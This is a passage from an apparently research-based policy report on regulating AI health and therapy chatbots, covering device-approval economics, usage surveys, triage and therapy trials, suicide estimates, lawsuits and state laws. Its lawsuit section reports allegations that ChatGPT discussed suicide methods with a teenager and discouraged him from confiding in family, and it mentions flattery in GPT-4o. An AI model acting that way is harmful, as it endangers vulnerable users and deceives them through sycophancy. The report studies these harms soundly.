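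The study doesn't show how much safety testing governments should require, because both places required stents to be safe. In a summary for an LSE blog, the economists advise care in applying their results to other products. The stent market also had well-informed buyers, since heart specialists read published trials closely, unlike people who ask a chatbot about chest pain.

### New kinds of device and lighter rules

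The maker of the first device of its kind is at a further disadvantage because officials have no earlier product to compare it with. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the economist Ariel Stern found that the first high-risk device of a new type spent about seven months, or a third, longer in FDA review than later ones. The delay was shorter where the FDA had published clear guidelines on the evidence it wanted, and had little to do with how new the technology was.

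That finding is directly relevant to AI therapists. The developer of the first generative AI device for depression may wait months while officials decide what to ask for, and its competitors will then know what is required. A small company may therefore be sensible to wait for another to go first. The FDA could reduce the burden on the first developer by publishing its criteria early, without accepting weaker evidence.

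Governments can also loosen the rules for a type of device once they understand it. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Parker Rogers, another economist, compared types of device that the FDA had moved to a less demanding category with types it had not. Companies developed more and better devices of the types with looser rules, and small companies benefited most. Serious injuries and deaths from defective devices did not measurably increase. For some types they fell, possibly because companies had more to fear from lawsuits.

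These results support lighter rules for familiar products. But the FDA chose which devices to move, presumably types it considered safe enough. Nobody has comparable experience with AI therapists, so Rogers' results are weak evidence for relaxing the rules before any reach the market.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) covers 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorized. Sixty of them were involved in a total of 182 recalls, about 43 percent of which came within a year of authorization. The most common causes were wrong diagnoses or measurements. Devices whose makers had not reported testing them on patients were more likely to be recalled.

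Most of these devices reached the market by a route that often requires no new trial in patients, so the early recalls may result from requiring too little evidence. They may also reflect how easily users can notice a faulty measurement. After a recall, the maker often corrects the software and hospitals keep using it, so a recall does not always mean that the approval was a mistake.

### What carries over to AI software

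A developer can withdraw a chatbot quickly, so a wrongful approval may do less harm, which makes *a* smaller in the formula above. If quick withdrawal cut the harm to a tenth in the prostate cancer example, the best limit in the same trial would rise from 1.2 percent to about 4 percent. A reviewer could reasonably accept weaker evidence for such a product, but only if someone records what happens to patients, which no system did for stents in Europe.

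The stent study's reasoning about when testing is worthwhile also applies to AI. If health chatbots vary greatly in quality and a two-week test can separate the good from the bad, governments should require the test. The study's best trial length is a poor guide, however, because AI models are updated so often that many would be replaced before an additional 16 months of testing ended.

Software is cheap to copy and can be cheap to test. Grennan and Town assumed that a stent trial costs $1.6 million a month, whereas a tester can put thousands of questions to a chatbot for far less. Trials with patients remain slow, however, because computing power can't make depression improve or worsen faster. Low prices also make the benefits harder to measure. Peltzman and Philipson's group both worked from drug sales, but a free chatbot has no sales from which to estimate its value.

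A chatbot with many uses has no single best limit. The same model may advise both someone with a mild rash who could easily see a doctor and someone with a fatal illness and no treatment left. The person with the fatal illness would accept a large risk of useless advice, so a limit suited to them would be too lenient for the person with the rash. The calculation works better for an AI therapist sold to treat one condition, because the reviewer can ask how ill its patients are and what other help they could get.

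## How much AI medical information helps patients

If a government delayed a new health chatbot, how much people would lose depends on how good its advice is and what other help they have. Surveys show fairly well who asks chatbots about health and why, but there is much less evidence on whether the answers make anyone healthier.

### Who asks chatbots about health

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34 percent of American adults used chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes, based on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026. A quarter of all adults used them to work out what was causing symptoms, a fifth to understand lab results, and 15 percent to help decide whether to see a doctor.

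In a May poll by KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, 29 percent of adults said they used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17 percent two years earlier.

Company figures can be much higher. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* cites an OpenAI figure of around 40 million American adults a day. That is about half the number who, by KFF's count, ask any chatbot about health at least once a month. OpenAI's figure seems too high, so the independent surveys are a better guide.

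In the Pew survey, 44 percent of college graduates were users, compared with 23 percent of people with no education beyond high school. The figures were 48 percent for upper-income and 28 percent for lower-income adults, though KFF found a smaller difference by income. Only 17 percent of people aged 65 or over were users, although older people tend to have more illnesses to ask about.

### What users would do otherwise

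Most people have other sources of advice. In a separate poll in February and March, KFF (2026) found that 80 percent of adults had sought health information from a professional in the past year and 68 percent from a search engine, compared with 32 percent from AI. According to YouGov, only 8 percent of Americans turn to AI first, while 24 percent start with a search engine and 22 percent with a professional. In the KFF poll, 65 percent of people who had used AI for health said that wanting a quick answer was a major reason. If a new model arrived late, many of these users would lose some convenience, but the delay probably wouldn't harm their health.

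Other users have less access to care. In the same KFF poll, 19 percent gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason for using AI, and 18 percent had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. Among users with household incomes below $40,000, 32 percent cited cost. These people have the most to gain from a good chatbot, but they are also the least likely to have a doctor correct any bad advice it gives.

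A chatbot can also replace a doctor who was available. KFF found that 42 percent of people who asked AI about their physical health did not follow up with a doctor, but many of them may never have planned to. West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* is a more useful measure because it counts only people who said AI advice kept them from seeing a provider they "otherwise would have seen". Fourteen percent of recent users said this, according to Raynes and Maese in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*. They convert this to 14 million adults, but that is hard to reconcile with their finding that only a quarter of adults have ever used AI for health, so the percentage is the safer figure.

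Someone with a cold who skips a medical visit saves money and frees an appointment, but someone with early pneumonia who skips one may end up in the hospital. The poll did not establish which of the skipped visits were needed.

Users' opinions don't establish how much the information helps either. In the Pew survey, 95 percent of users found it at least somewhat helpful, while in the Gallup poll, 11 percent of recent users reported getting advice they believed was unsafe. But medical advice is a credence good, meaning that patients often can't judge its quality even after using it, so some satisfied users will have received bad advice and some worried users good advice.

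### Whether the model knows the answer

A chatbot improves someone's health only if the model can produce the right answer, the person gets that answer from the conversation, and acting on it helps. Most studies test only one of these steps, and people often treat success at the first step as proof of the other two.

Models have done well on medical exam questions for years, but their scores can overstate their medical knowledge. *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* (Tobey, Carr and colleagues, 2026) describes a September 2025 Microsoft Research study in which six leading models often still chose the right answer after researchers removed an image that the question depended on.

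Triage, deciding how urgently someone needs care, is a more practical test. The best-known triage study, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), tested ChatGPT Health soon after its launch, using 60 cases written by clinicians. It presented each case in 16 variations, producing 960 responses, and three physicians independently judged each case's urgency, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*.

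The chatbot recommended less urgent care than needed in 52 percent of the emergencies. It handled textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions well. But Digital Health reports that the chatbot told some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, or impending respiratory failure to get checked within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

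That result is alarming, but the test differed from an ordinary conversation. The chatbot had to choose one of four letters, use only the information in the message and state its confidence as a number, and it could not ask questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that these rules help explain the failures. Its researchers gave five frontier models 17 scenarios, both under these rules and as messages like those a patient might write. In some open models, they also found that features related to medicine were active while the model processed the case but inactive when it chose a letter.

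The 52 percent figure is a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health fails real users, because patients don't ask it to answer with a letter. The figure also rests on a small number of cases, each repeated many times, so a few difficult ones could change it substantially. Still, the chatbot recognized a stroke in the same format, which suggests it had more trouble with less obvious emergencies.

A November 2026 study tested newer models on questions about breathing problems. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared 150 responses from each of three models with urgency levels set in advance:

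| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact or acceptable urgency, all cases | 89% | 82% | 75% |
| Too little urgency, all cases | 5% | 9% | 13% |
| Too much urgency, all cases | 5% | 7% | 7% |
| Too little urgency, high-risk cases | 8% | 16% | 22% |

The differences give some idea of what people lose when a better model is delayed. In high-risk cases, the risk of getting advice that is not urgent enough was 14 percentage points higher with Grok 4.1 than with ChatGPT-5.5. But each high-risk figure comes from only 50 responses. ChatGPT-5.5 made four such errors, so its true rate could plausibly be from 3 to 19 percent. Before the study appeared, OpenAI had replaced ChatGPT-5.5 as its best model, first with GPT-5.6 and then with GPT-6 Astra.

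These numbers don't show that chatbots improved from 52 percent to 8 percent during 2026, because the two studies used different cases and methods.

### Whether people get the answer in conversation

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports the main experiment on conversation. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a terrible headache, and agreed on the best of five responses to each, from staying home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

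The researchers then asked 1,298 British adults to imagine they were the patients. They randomly assigned each person to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Participants chose how to respond and named the conditions they had in mind.

The models named a relevant condition 95 percent of the time when given the full scenarios directly. People using the same models did so less than 34.5 percent of the time. The comparison group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the people using the models, which works out to a little under half the time.

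Users missed the right answer for two reasons. First, they left out important details. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and in only seven of those did the user mention more symptoms later. As a result, the models named a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 percent of conversations. Second, users often failed to pick out the right suggestion, which led to more missed answers than the incomplete information did. The models offered about two possible conditions per conversation, and only a third of those were correct.

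The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

Knowing where to go matters more to a patient than naming the condition, and the chatbots did no measurable harm to that decision. All four groups chose the best response about 43 percent of the time. The models themselves were right only 56 percent of the time, so the problem came partly from errors in their answers as well as from how they communicated them.

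The experiment doesn't show whether today's chatbots are better than a search engine. The researchers collected their data from August to October 2024, and developers have since replaced all three models with much stronger ones. A newer chatbot may ask for missing details or state one clear recommendation. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical tests but thought it unclear whether real users would benefit. The participants were also healthy people acting out a script. Someone in pain might describe their symptoms better, or panic and describe them worse.

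The study also shows that tests with simulated patients can miss this problem. When the researchers replaced the participants with an AI system playing the patient, the system named a relevant condition in 61 percent of cases, far more often than real people did. Its results did not predict which scenarios people would find difficult.

### Whether health improves

Some of the best evidence on how AI affects patients' health comes from Penda Health's primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, where the AI advises the clinician instead of the patient. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often work without a doctor to consult. A tool called AI Consult checks their notes during each visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal, with advice if it detects a problem.

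In an early study of nearly 40,000 visits, independent physicians found that clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues later tested whether patients did better in a randomized trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in mid-2026. They assigned 52 clinical officers to work with the tool and 51 to work without it, then followed more than 9,000 patients for 14 days and counted treatment failures, which included deaths and unresolved symptoms.

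Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the comparison group. But the groups came from different mixes of clinics, and one clinic supplied 23 percent of the AI group but only 9 percent of the comparison group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the estimated odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool. The trial did not establish a benefit, because the plausible range ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher.

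The NPR story *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (Michigan Public, 2026) describes the result as a 23 percent decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. Readers could easily miss that this figure is adjusted and that the actual number of failures was slightly higher with AI (102) than without it (94).

The quality of care did seem to improve. In 2,000 visits that reviewers examined, clinicians with the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and an appropriate treatment plan. Better care may have had little effect on failures because most patients recover from a cough or fever whatever the clinician does. If 20 of every 1,000 patients do badly, a tool that prevents a quarter of those failures helps only five of the 1,000. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, said a trial would need about 139,000 patients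 to detect a meaningful difference, according to Michigan Public.

An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92 percent of them safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 20 percent. The panel thought 72 percent of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow an alert were unjustified. Trained professionals can therefore also fail to use a correct answer, although for different reasons than the public in Bean's experiment.

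A benefit too small for the trial to detect could still be worth having. The researchers' best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. The AI model cost 4 cents per patient, or $40 per 1,000, so if that estimate is right, preventing one failure cost $8 in model use. Patients in the AI group also spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics. Neither figure includes the cost of building and maintaining the system.

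The reviewers found no serious harm caused by the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. Penda already audited its clinicians' work, so the tool might help more in clinics with lower standards. The trial used the May 2025 version of GPT-4o, which is long out of date. A newer model might give better advice, but clinicians might not be any more likely to follow it.

Neither randomized study tested a chatbot where it could do the most good, among sick people who have no other help. Penda's patients all saw a clinician, and Bean's comparison group could use the internet and had no real illness. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford doctor who did not work on the Kenyan trial, told NPR that AI may have its biggest effect by giving people timely access to care, which the trial did not measure.

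### The same error rate in three settings

As with the benefit of a new service, the right comparison for a chatbot's errors is with what people would otherwise have.

Older online tools also made mistakes. *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy*, a 2023 study, used the records of 37 emergency department patients. It rated advice from WebMD's symptom checker as unsafe for 19 percent of patients, compared with 14 percent for the rival checker Ada, 22 percent for GPT-4 and 41 percent for the older GPT-3.5. At that time, someone who switched from a symptom checker to a free chatbot may well have got worse advice.

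Suppose 1,000 people have symptoms that need emergency care. A chatbot would miss 8 percent of these emergencies, the rate for ChatGPT-5.5 in the November study. A doctor would miss 3 percent, a symptom checker would miss 19 percent, and 60 percent of people with no advice would stay home. The figures for the doctor and for people without advice are invented.

| What people would otherwise have | Emergencies missed without the chatbot | Emergencies missed with it | Difference |
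|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor | 30 | 80 | 50 more |
| A symptom checker | 190 | 80 | 110 fewer |
| No advice | 600 | 80 | 520 fewer |

A hospital should not replace its doctors with this chatbot, but a health ministry might reasonably offer it in villages without a clinic.

The table's figures are correct only if everyone gets the right advice from the conversation and follows it. If 30 percent of the people whose emergencies the chatbot could recognize didn't get the right advice or didn't follow it, the chatbot would help only 644 of the 1,000, and 356 would go without care. That is still fewer than 600, but it is almost 12 times as many as the doctor would miss.

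In the Gallup poll, 14 percent of recent users had skipped a visit because of AI advice, and 16 percent had used AI because they could not access a provider. Suppose each group has 1,000 emergencies. If conversations work perfectly, the chatbot causes 50 more missed emergencies in the first group and prevents 520 in the second, a large net gain. If conversations fail 30 percent of the time, it causes 326 and prevents 244, so the public is worse off. The real balance is probably better than that, because people who skip a visit are likely to have milder symptoms.

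The harm from false alarms also depends on the setting. Suppose that 99,000 people with minor illnesses also consult the chatbot, and it wrongly sends 5 percent of them to the hospital. Those 4,950 unnecessary trips amount to between nine and ten for each of the 520 emergencies it catches among people with no other advice. Most people would accept that if the hospital were ten minutes away, but families who spend a week's wages on the journey might soon stop following the chatbot's advice.

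## How much AI mental health support helps and harms

A chatbot does the most good for people who would otherwise get no help, and many people with depression or anxiety are in that position. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly half of American adults with a mental illness went without treatment in 2024. According to *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026), only 23 percent of people with depression in high-income countries, and 8 percent in poorer countries, receive even minimally adequate treatment. Average waits for mental health services exceed three months.

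### Who turns to chatbots for support

A KFF poll in early 2026 found that 16 percent of American adults had used AI for mental health information or advice in the past year. The share was 28 percent among adults under 30 and 30 percent among people without health insurance, about twice the share among the insured. Of the people who had used AI this way, 42 percent later saw a mental health professional.

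RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2 percent of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1 percent a year earlier. That is about 8.2 million people, nearly as many as had received professional counseling (19.8 percent). Of those who had asked a chatbot for help, 63 percent had told nobody, so their parents and doctors may not know to correct any bad advice it gave.

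Lack of care explains only part of why people turn to AI for emotional support. Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed 202 adults who had recent mental health problems and had used AI for this purpose. Most were already receiving care, and their most common reason for using AI was that they did not want to burden other people. RAND likewise found more use among young people who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health. Without a chatbot to talk to at night, these users may tell nobody, even if they have a therapist. But Varadarajan's survey covered only people who already used AI, so it can't show how common this is.

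In RAND's survey, 92 percent of young users called the advice at least somewhat helpful, though the researchers warn that this may reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter. The wider public is more pessimistic. In Kikuchi and colleagues' Pew survey, 36 percent of adults thought chatbots did more to hurt than help people who used them for depression, while 17 percent thought the opposite.

### The Therabot trial

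Therabot is a generative chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built to deliver therapy. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2025) reports a trial of 210 adults who had depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 of them to get access to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted users to chat every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

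Over eight weeks, average depression scores, on a scale from 0 to 27, fell by 7.9 points in the Therabot group and 4.2 points in the waiting-list group, according to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. Anxiety and worries about weight also improved more with Therabot.

Dartmouth's announcement, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), reported an average 51 percent reduction in depression symptoms among people who used the chatbot, Therabot. But people without it improved more than half as much as those who used it, perhaps because many people seek help when they feel worst and would have recovered somewhat anyway. The 3.7-point difference between the two groups' improvements is a better estimate of Therabot's effect.

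Even that estimate may be too high. People on a waiting list know they are not getting the treatment, and some may put off looking for other help. The Therabot group had daily attention and reason to expect an improvement. *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials* (Druart, Faria and colleagues, 2026) is an ongoing review of the comparison groups in chatbot trials, prompted by problems like these.

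Staff also read Therabot's replies after it had sent them. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, a total of 28 interventions for 106 people. At that rate, a service with a million users would need about 264,000 interventions over a similar period. Companies that run general-purpose chatbots do not have clinicians read every reply, so the trial is evidence for a supervised service like the one Limbic is offering in the TEMPO pilot. Heinz said that no generative AI was ready to work fully on its own in mental health.

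### Whether the benefit holds against other treatments

Researchers can get a fairer result with an active comparison, in which the second group also gets something, such as group therapy, a book or another chatbot.

*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* reports the largest recent trial, in which Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to 12 weeks with an AI platform, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. On an anxiety scale from 0 to 21, the AI group improved by 2.17 points more than the therapy group and 2.15 points more than the waiting list.

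Those two figures are almost equal, so group therapy reduced anxiety no more than waiting did. Outperforming group therapy in this trial is therefore weak evidence that AI can match good human therapy. The AI group also scored about two points lower on depression than the waiting-list group, but symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ among the groups. A human support team was on call around the clock, according to EurekAlert!, so this trial also tested a supervised service.

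Kuta and colleagues' study matters more for regulation because it compared a specialized therapy app with ordinary ChatGPT. They assigned 147 adults to use the app, ChatGPT or neither for three weeks. Both chatbot groups did better than the group with neither on one depression questionnaire, by a little under half a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's scores vary). Neither chatbot group improved significantly more than that group on anxiety, well-being or a second depression questionnaire.

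The app did not significantly outperform ChatGPT on any measure, and 62 percent of the ChatGPT group finished all nine conversations, compared with 39 percent of the app group. If the app is no better than ChatGPT, delaying it would do little harm to mildly distressed people. But the trial was too small to rule out a useful difference, and it excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment.

*Conversational AI Agents for Mental Well-Being* (2025) describes a pilot with 60 Afghan women. Those who used GPT-4 with instructions to be empathetic and sensitive to trauma improved more than those who used standard GPT-4. A few lines of instructions may therefore matter, though each group had only about 20 people.

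Reviews that pool many trials give steadier averages. Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots*, combined 29 trials of chatbots that teach cognitive behavioral therapy, a common treatment in which people learn to question unhelpful thoughts and change their habits. The table gives the added improvement in standard deviations, with the plausible range in parentheses:

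| Trials | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Active comparison | 0.60 (0.35 to 0.85) | 0.18 (−0.02 to 0.39) |
| Waiting list or nothing | 0.49 (0.29 to 0.69) | 0.28 (0.19 to 0.37) |
| Chatbots that follow fixed rules | 0.59 (0.37 to 0.81) | 0.33 (0.23 to 0.44) |
| Chatbots that use AI | 0.52 (0.27 to 0.76) | 0.16 (−0.07 to 0.39) |

An improvement of 0.6 standard deviations would leave about 73 percent of chatbot users better off than the average person in the comparison group. Chatbots reduce depression more than active comparisons do, but they may not reduce anxiety more. "Active" is a loose category that includes usual care and activities that researchers chose only to keep people occupied. Gong and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as low, partly because participants usually knew which treatment they were getting.

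Most of this evidence is about older technology. Only two of the ten trials in *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested generative chatbots. The chatbots in the other eight gave replies from a prepared set. This paper too found a benefit for depression but almost none for anxiety. A review of trials with adolescents and young adults, *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, found no statistically significant effect of generative chatbots on depression, although its estimate was very imprecise.

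The gains may also fade. At follow-up, Gong and colleagues found a smaller benefit for depression and no significant benefit for anxiety. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites an earlier review of 18 trials in which no substantial benefit remained after three months.

### Emotional conversations outside treatment

Most people who tell a chatbot about their feelings are not following a course of therapy. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Oxford and Britain's AI Security Institute, studied something closer to ordinary use. The researchers had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and randomly assigned them to discuss either emotional matters or politics. They also adjusted the model's internal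 activity so that it acted like a warm friend with some people and was colder and more formal with others.

After a month, people who had discussed their emotions with an AI had slightly worse emotional health than people who had discussed politics with it. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 48th. The political group was better off than a separate group that used the AI only once, while the emotional group was no worse off than that group. Emotional conversations may therefore have taken time from something more useful without doing direct harm.

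The friendlier models improved people's mood at first, but the effect weakened and their health did not improve. For every 23 people who talked to a friendly model instead of a cold one, about one more came to want the conversations more while liking them less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as an early sign of dependence. When the conversations were also emotional, there was one additional case for every 11 people.

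*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), a smaller trial with 183 participants, compared daily conversations with Replika, a popular AI companion, to playing word games. After 21 days, there was no overall difference between the groups in loneliness or relationships, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

These results do not contradict the Therabot trial. People with depression have more room to improve than the general public, and Therabot's developers trained it on conversations that experts had prepared. But the results make it risky to infer from depressed patients' gains with Therabot that lonely people gain from hours of talk with a general-purpose chatbot.

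### OpenAI's estimate of suicidal conversations

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the estimate comes to about 1.2 million people a week.

The estimate shows how many people may need a good response, but not whether ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. About one in 20 American adults seriously thinks about suicide each year, and some of them will tell a chatbot, just as some tell a friend or type their thoughts into a search engine. The estimate also depends on software that looks for explicit signs, so it will miss people who only hint at their intentions and may count some who are writing fiction.

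Suppose a million suicidal people talk to a chatbot, and 1,000 of them would have died within a year without it. If the chatbot reduced deaths by a tenth, 900 people would die, and if it increased them by a tenth, 1,100 would. In either case, OpenAI's weekly count could be the same, and hundreds of families could find disturbing conversations on a relative's phone. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would need to compare similar people with and without the chatbot, or with different versions of it.

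### The lawsuits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot discussed methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. In November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had violated its terms by getting around the safeguards.

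Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed that month, four over suicides and three from people who said ChatGPT had caused delusions or other psychological harm. They mainly concern GPT-4o. OpenAI had once withdrawn an update to that model because it made the model too flattering. No jury had decided any of these claims by early 2026.

In January 2026, Google and Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters, agreed to settle several families' lawsuits. One was the Florida case in which a judge had declined to hold that a chatbot's answers were protected speech. The settlements compensate those families but leave other courts without a ruling on a developer's legal duty to a suicidal user.

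Chat transcripts from lawsuits can be strong evidence about a particular conversation. If a chatbot explained a suicide method or told a teenager to keep a suicide plan secret, its developer should fix that whether or not the chatbot prevents more deaths than it causes. But lawsuits are a biased sample of conversations, because those that persuaded someone to stay alive don't lead to lawsuits.

### How chatbots reply to people in crisis

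Researchers have mostly tested chatbots' replies with invented messages, and Varadarajan and colleagues describe the results as mixed. Models respond appropriately to questions about suicide when the risk is very high or very low, but depart from experts' judgments when the risk is intermediate. They are sometimes more accurate than trained clinicians at rating other people's replies to suicidal thoughts, but are worse than clinicians at responding safely to delusions.

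The middle of the risk range may matter most, because a person in danger may hint at it long before stating a plan. Many of these tests also use a single message, whereas Adam Raine's conversations went on for months. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Clinical trials follow people over time, but they tend to exclude those at high risk, and many have not checked for harm. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* cites a review in which only two trials had explicitly monitored adverse events.

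In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, people who had thought about suicide in the past year reported about the same benefits from AI as others did, but they also reported relying on it more and getting more replies that encouraged harm. This doesn't show that the replies worsened their condition. People in greater distress may ask more dangerous questions, and a chatbot that goes along with whatever users say will then give more dangerous answers.

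In the survey, people with the most severe problems were the least likely to want a chatbot to refer them to crisis services. A developer that shows a hotline number at every mention of suicide may protect itself while driving away some of the people in most danger. But some people who dislike a referral may still need one, and the survey did not measure whether showing the number every time keeps more of them safe.

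### How regulation can remove the safer product

Woebot was a therapy chatbot whose staff wrote its replies in advance, so it could not generate a dangerous answer of its own. In its first trial, depression fell more among students who used it for two weeks than among students who received only information, according to *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*. The company shut the app down in June 2025, while general-purpose chatbots, which can say almost anything, stayed available without review.

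Woebot's founder, Alison Darcy, blamed its closure largely on the cost and difficulty of getting FDA authorization. In her account for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, preparing for regulation involved regular meetings of a safety committee chaired by an outside doctor. A specialist with a doctorate monitored problems, and other staff documented every event and had 24 hours to report the serious ones. She warns that when doing the right thing is "prohibitively expensive and painfully slow", people may start to act as if no rules applied to them.

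Woebot's closure is one example of regulation contributing to a company's failure, but other causes probably mattered too. Darcy also said that AI was advancing faster than the FDA could regulate it. The company wanted to use large language models, and the agency had not decided what evidence a therapy product built on them would need. By 2025, Woebot's scripted replies also had to compete with free chatbots that could discuss anything. Whether authorization was worth its cost also depended on expected income, which was uncertain because American insurers rarely paid for therapy apps.

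Darcy reports that more than 1.5 million people used Woebot and that the company detected no serious adverse events. The American suicide rate is about 14 per 100,000 people a year. If 1.5 million people each used the app for one month, about 17 of them would die by suicide in that month even if the app had no effect. The company detected none, which suggests that it could not see most of what happened to its users.

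So nobody knows how much safer Woebot was than ChatGPT. To see why this matters, suppose (with invented numbers) that 100,000 people want to talk to a chatbot about depression. A specialized product would seriously harm 10 of them, and a general-purpose chatbot would harm 40. If the cost of review forces the specialized product off the market and 60,000 of its users switch to the general-purpose chatbot, 24 people come to serious harm instead of 10. In this example, review increases harm whenever more than a quarter of users switch. If the two products were equally safe, switching would do no additional harm.

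The FDA's intended-use test makes such a switch likely. Labels can also mislead users. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* notes that a Character.AI character named "Licensed CBT Therapist" had reportedly hosted nearly 20 million chats.

### State laws on AI therapy and companions

The states have tried several remedies, which differ mainly in what they cover:

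| Measure | What it covers | Main rule | Does it require evaluation before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois ban, August 2025 | Anyone offering therapy to the public | A licensed professional must provide the therapy | No, it bans the service instead |
| Utah law, May 2025 | Chatbots that users could reasonably take for therapists | Tell users they are talking to AI, and limit the sale of their data | No |
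| California companion chatbot law, January 2026 | Chatbots able to meet users' social needs | Have a procedure for suicidal users, with added protections for children | No |
| California bill, vetoed October 2025 | Companion chatbots available to children | Offer only chatbots that could not foreseeably cause listed harms | In effect, yes |

Illinois lets therapists use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but not to conduct therapy. Violations can bring fines of up to $10,000. The ban applies regardless of the evidence for a product, so it would exclude even a chatbot that had succeeded in a trial. A general-purpose chatbot whose developer doesn't advertise therapy can still discuss depression with people in Illinois.

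Utah's law is somewhat broader because it depends on what a reasonable user would believe as well as what the company claims. It also gives companies a partial defense in court if they document their safety practices, including testing and the involvement of licensed therapists. This rewards evaluation without requiring companies to get approval before release. But disclosure alone may do little for people who already know they are talking to a machine and prefer it for that reason.

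California's law applies to chatbots based on what they can do, so it could cover some general-purpose products that the Illinois ban misses. Operators must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. If they know a user is a child, they must also remind the child every three hours to take a break. From July 2027, they must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. Those reports could help researchers, although a high number might mean either that a chatbot detects crises well or that it refers people unnecessarily.

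The vetoed bill would have been much stricter. It would have barred companies from offering children any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of conduct such as encouraging self-harm. Tobey and colleagues conclude that in practice the bill would probably have required evaluation before release, because a company could hardly claim to meet that standard without testing. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, he said that restrictions this broad might amount to a total ban for minors.

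That worry was reasonable, because a developer can show that a generative chatbot rarely encourages self-harm but not that it is incapable of doing so. A limit on the rate of dangerous replies would be easier to meet and to test. Still, unlike the Illinois ban and the FDA's rules, the bill would have applied to the products children use, whatever their makers called them.

### Whether bans change what people use

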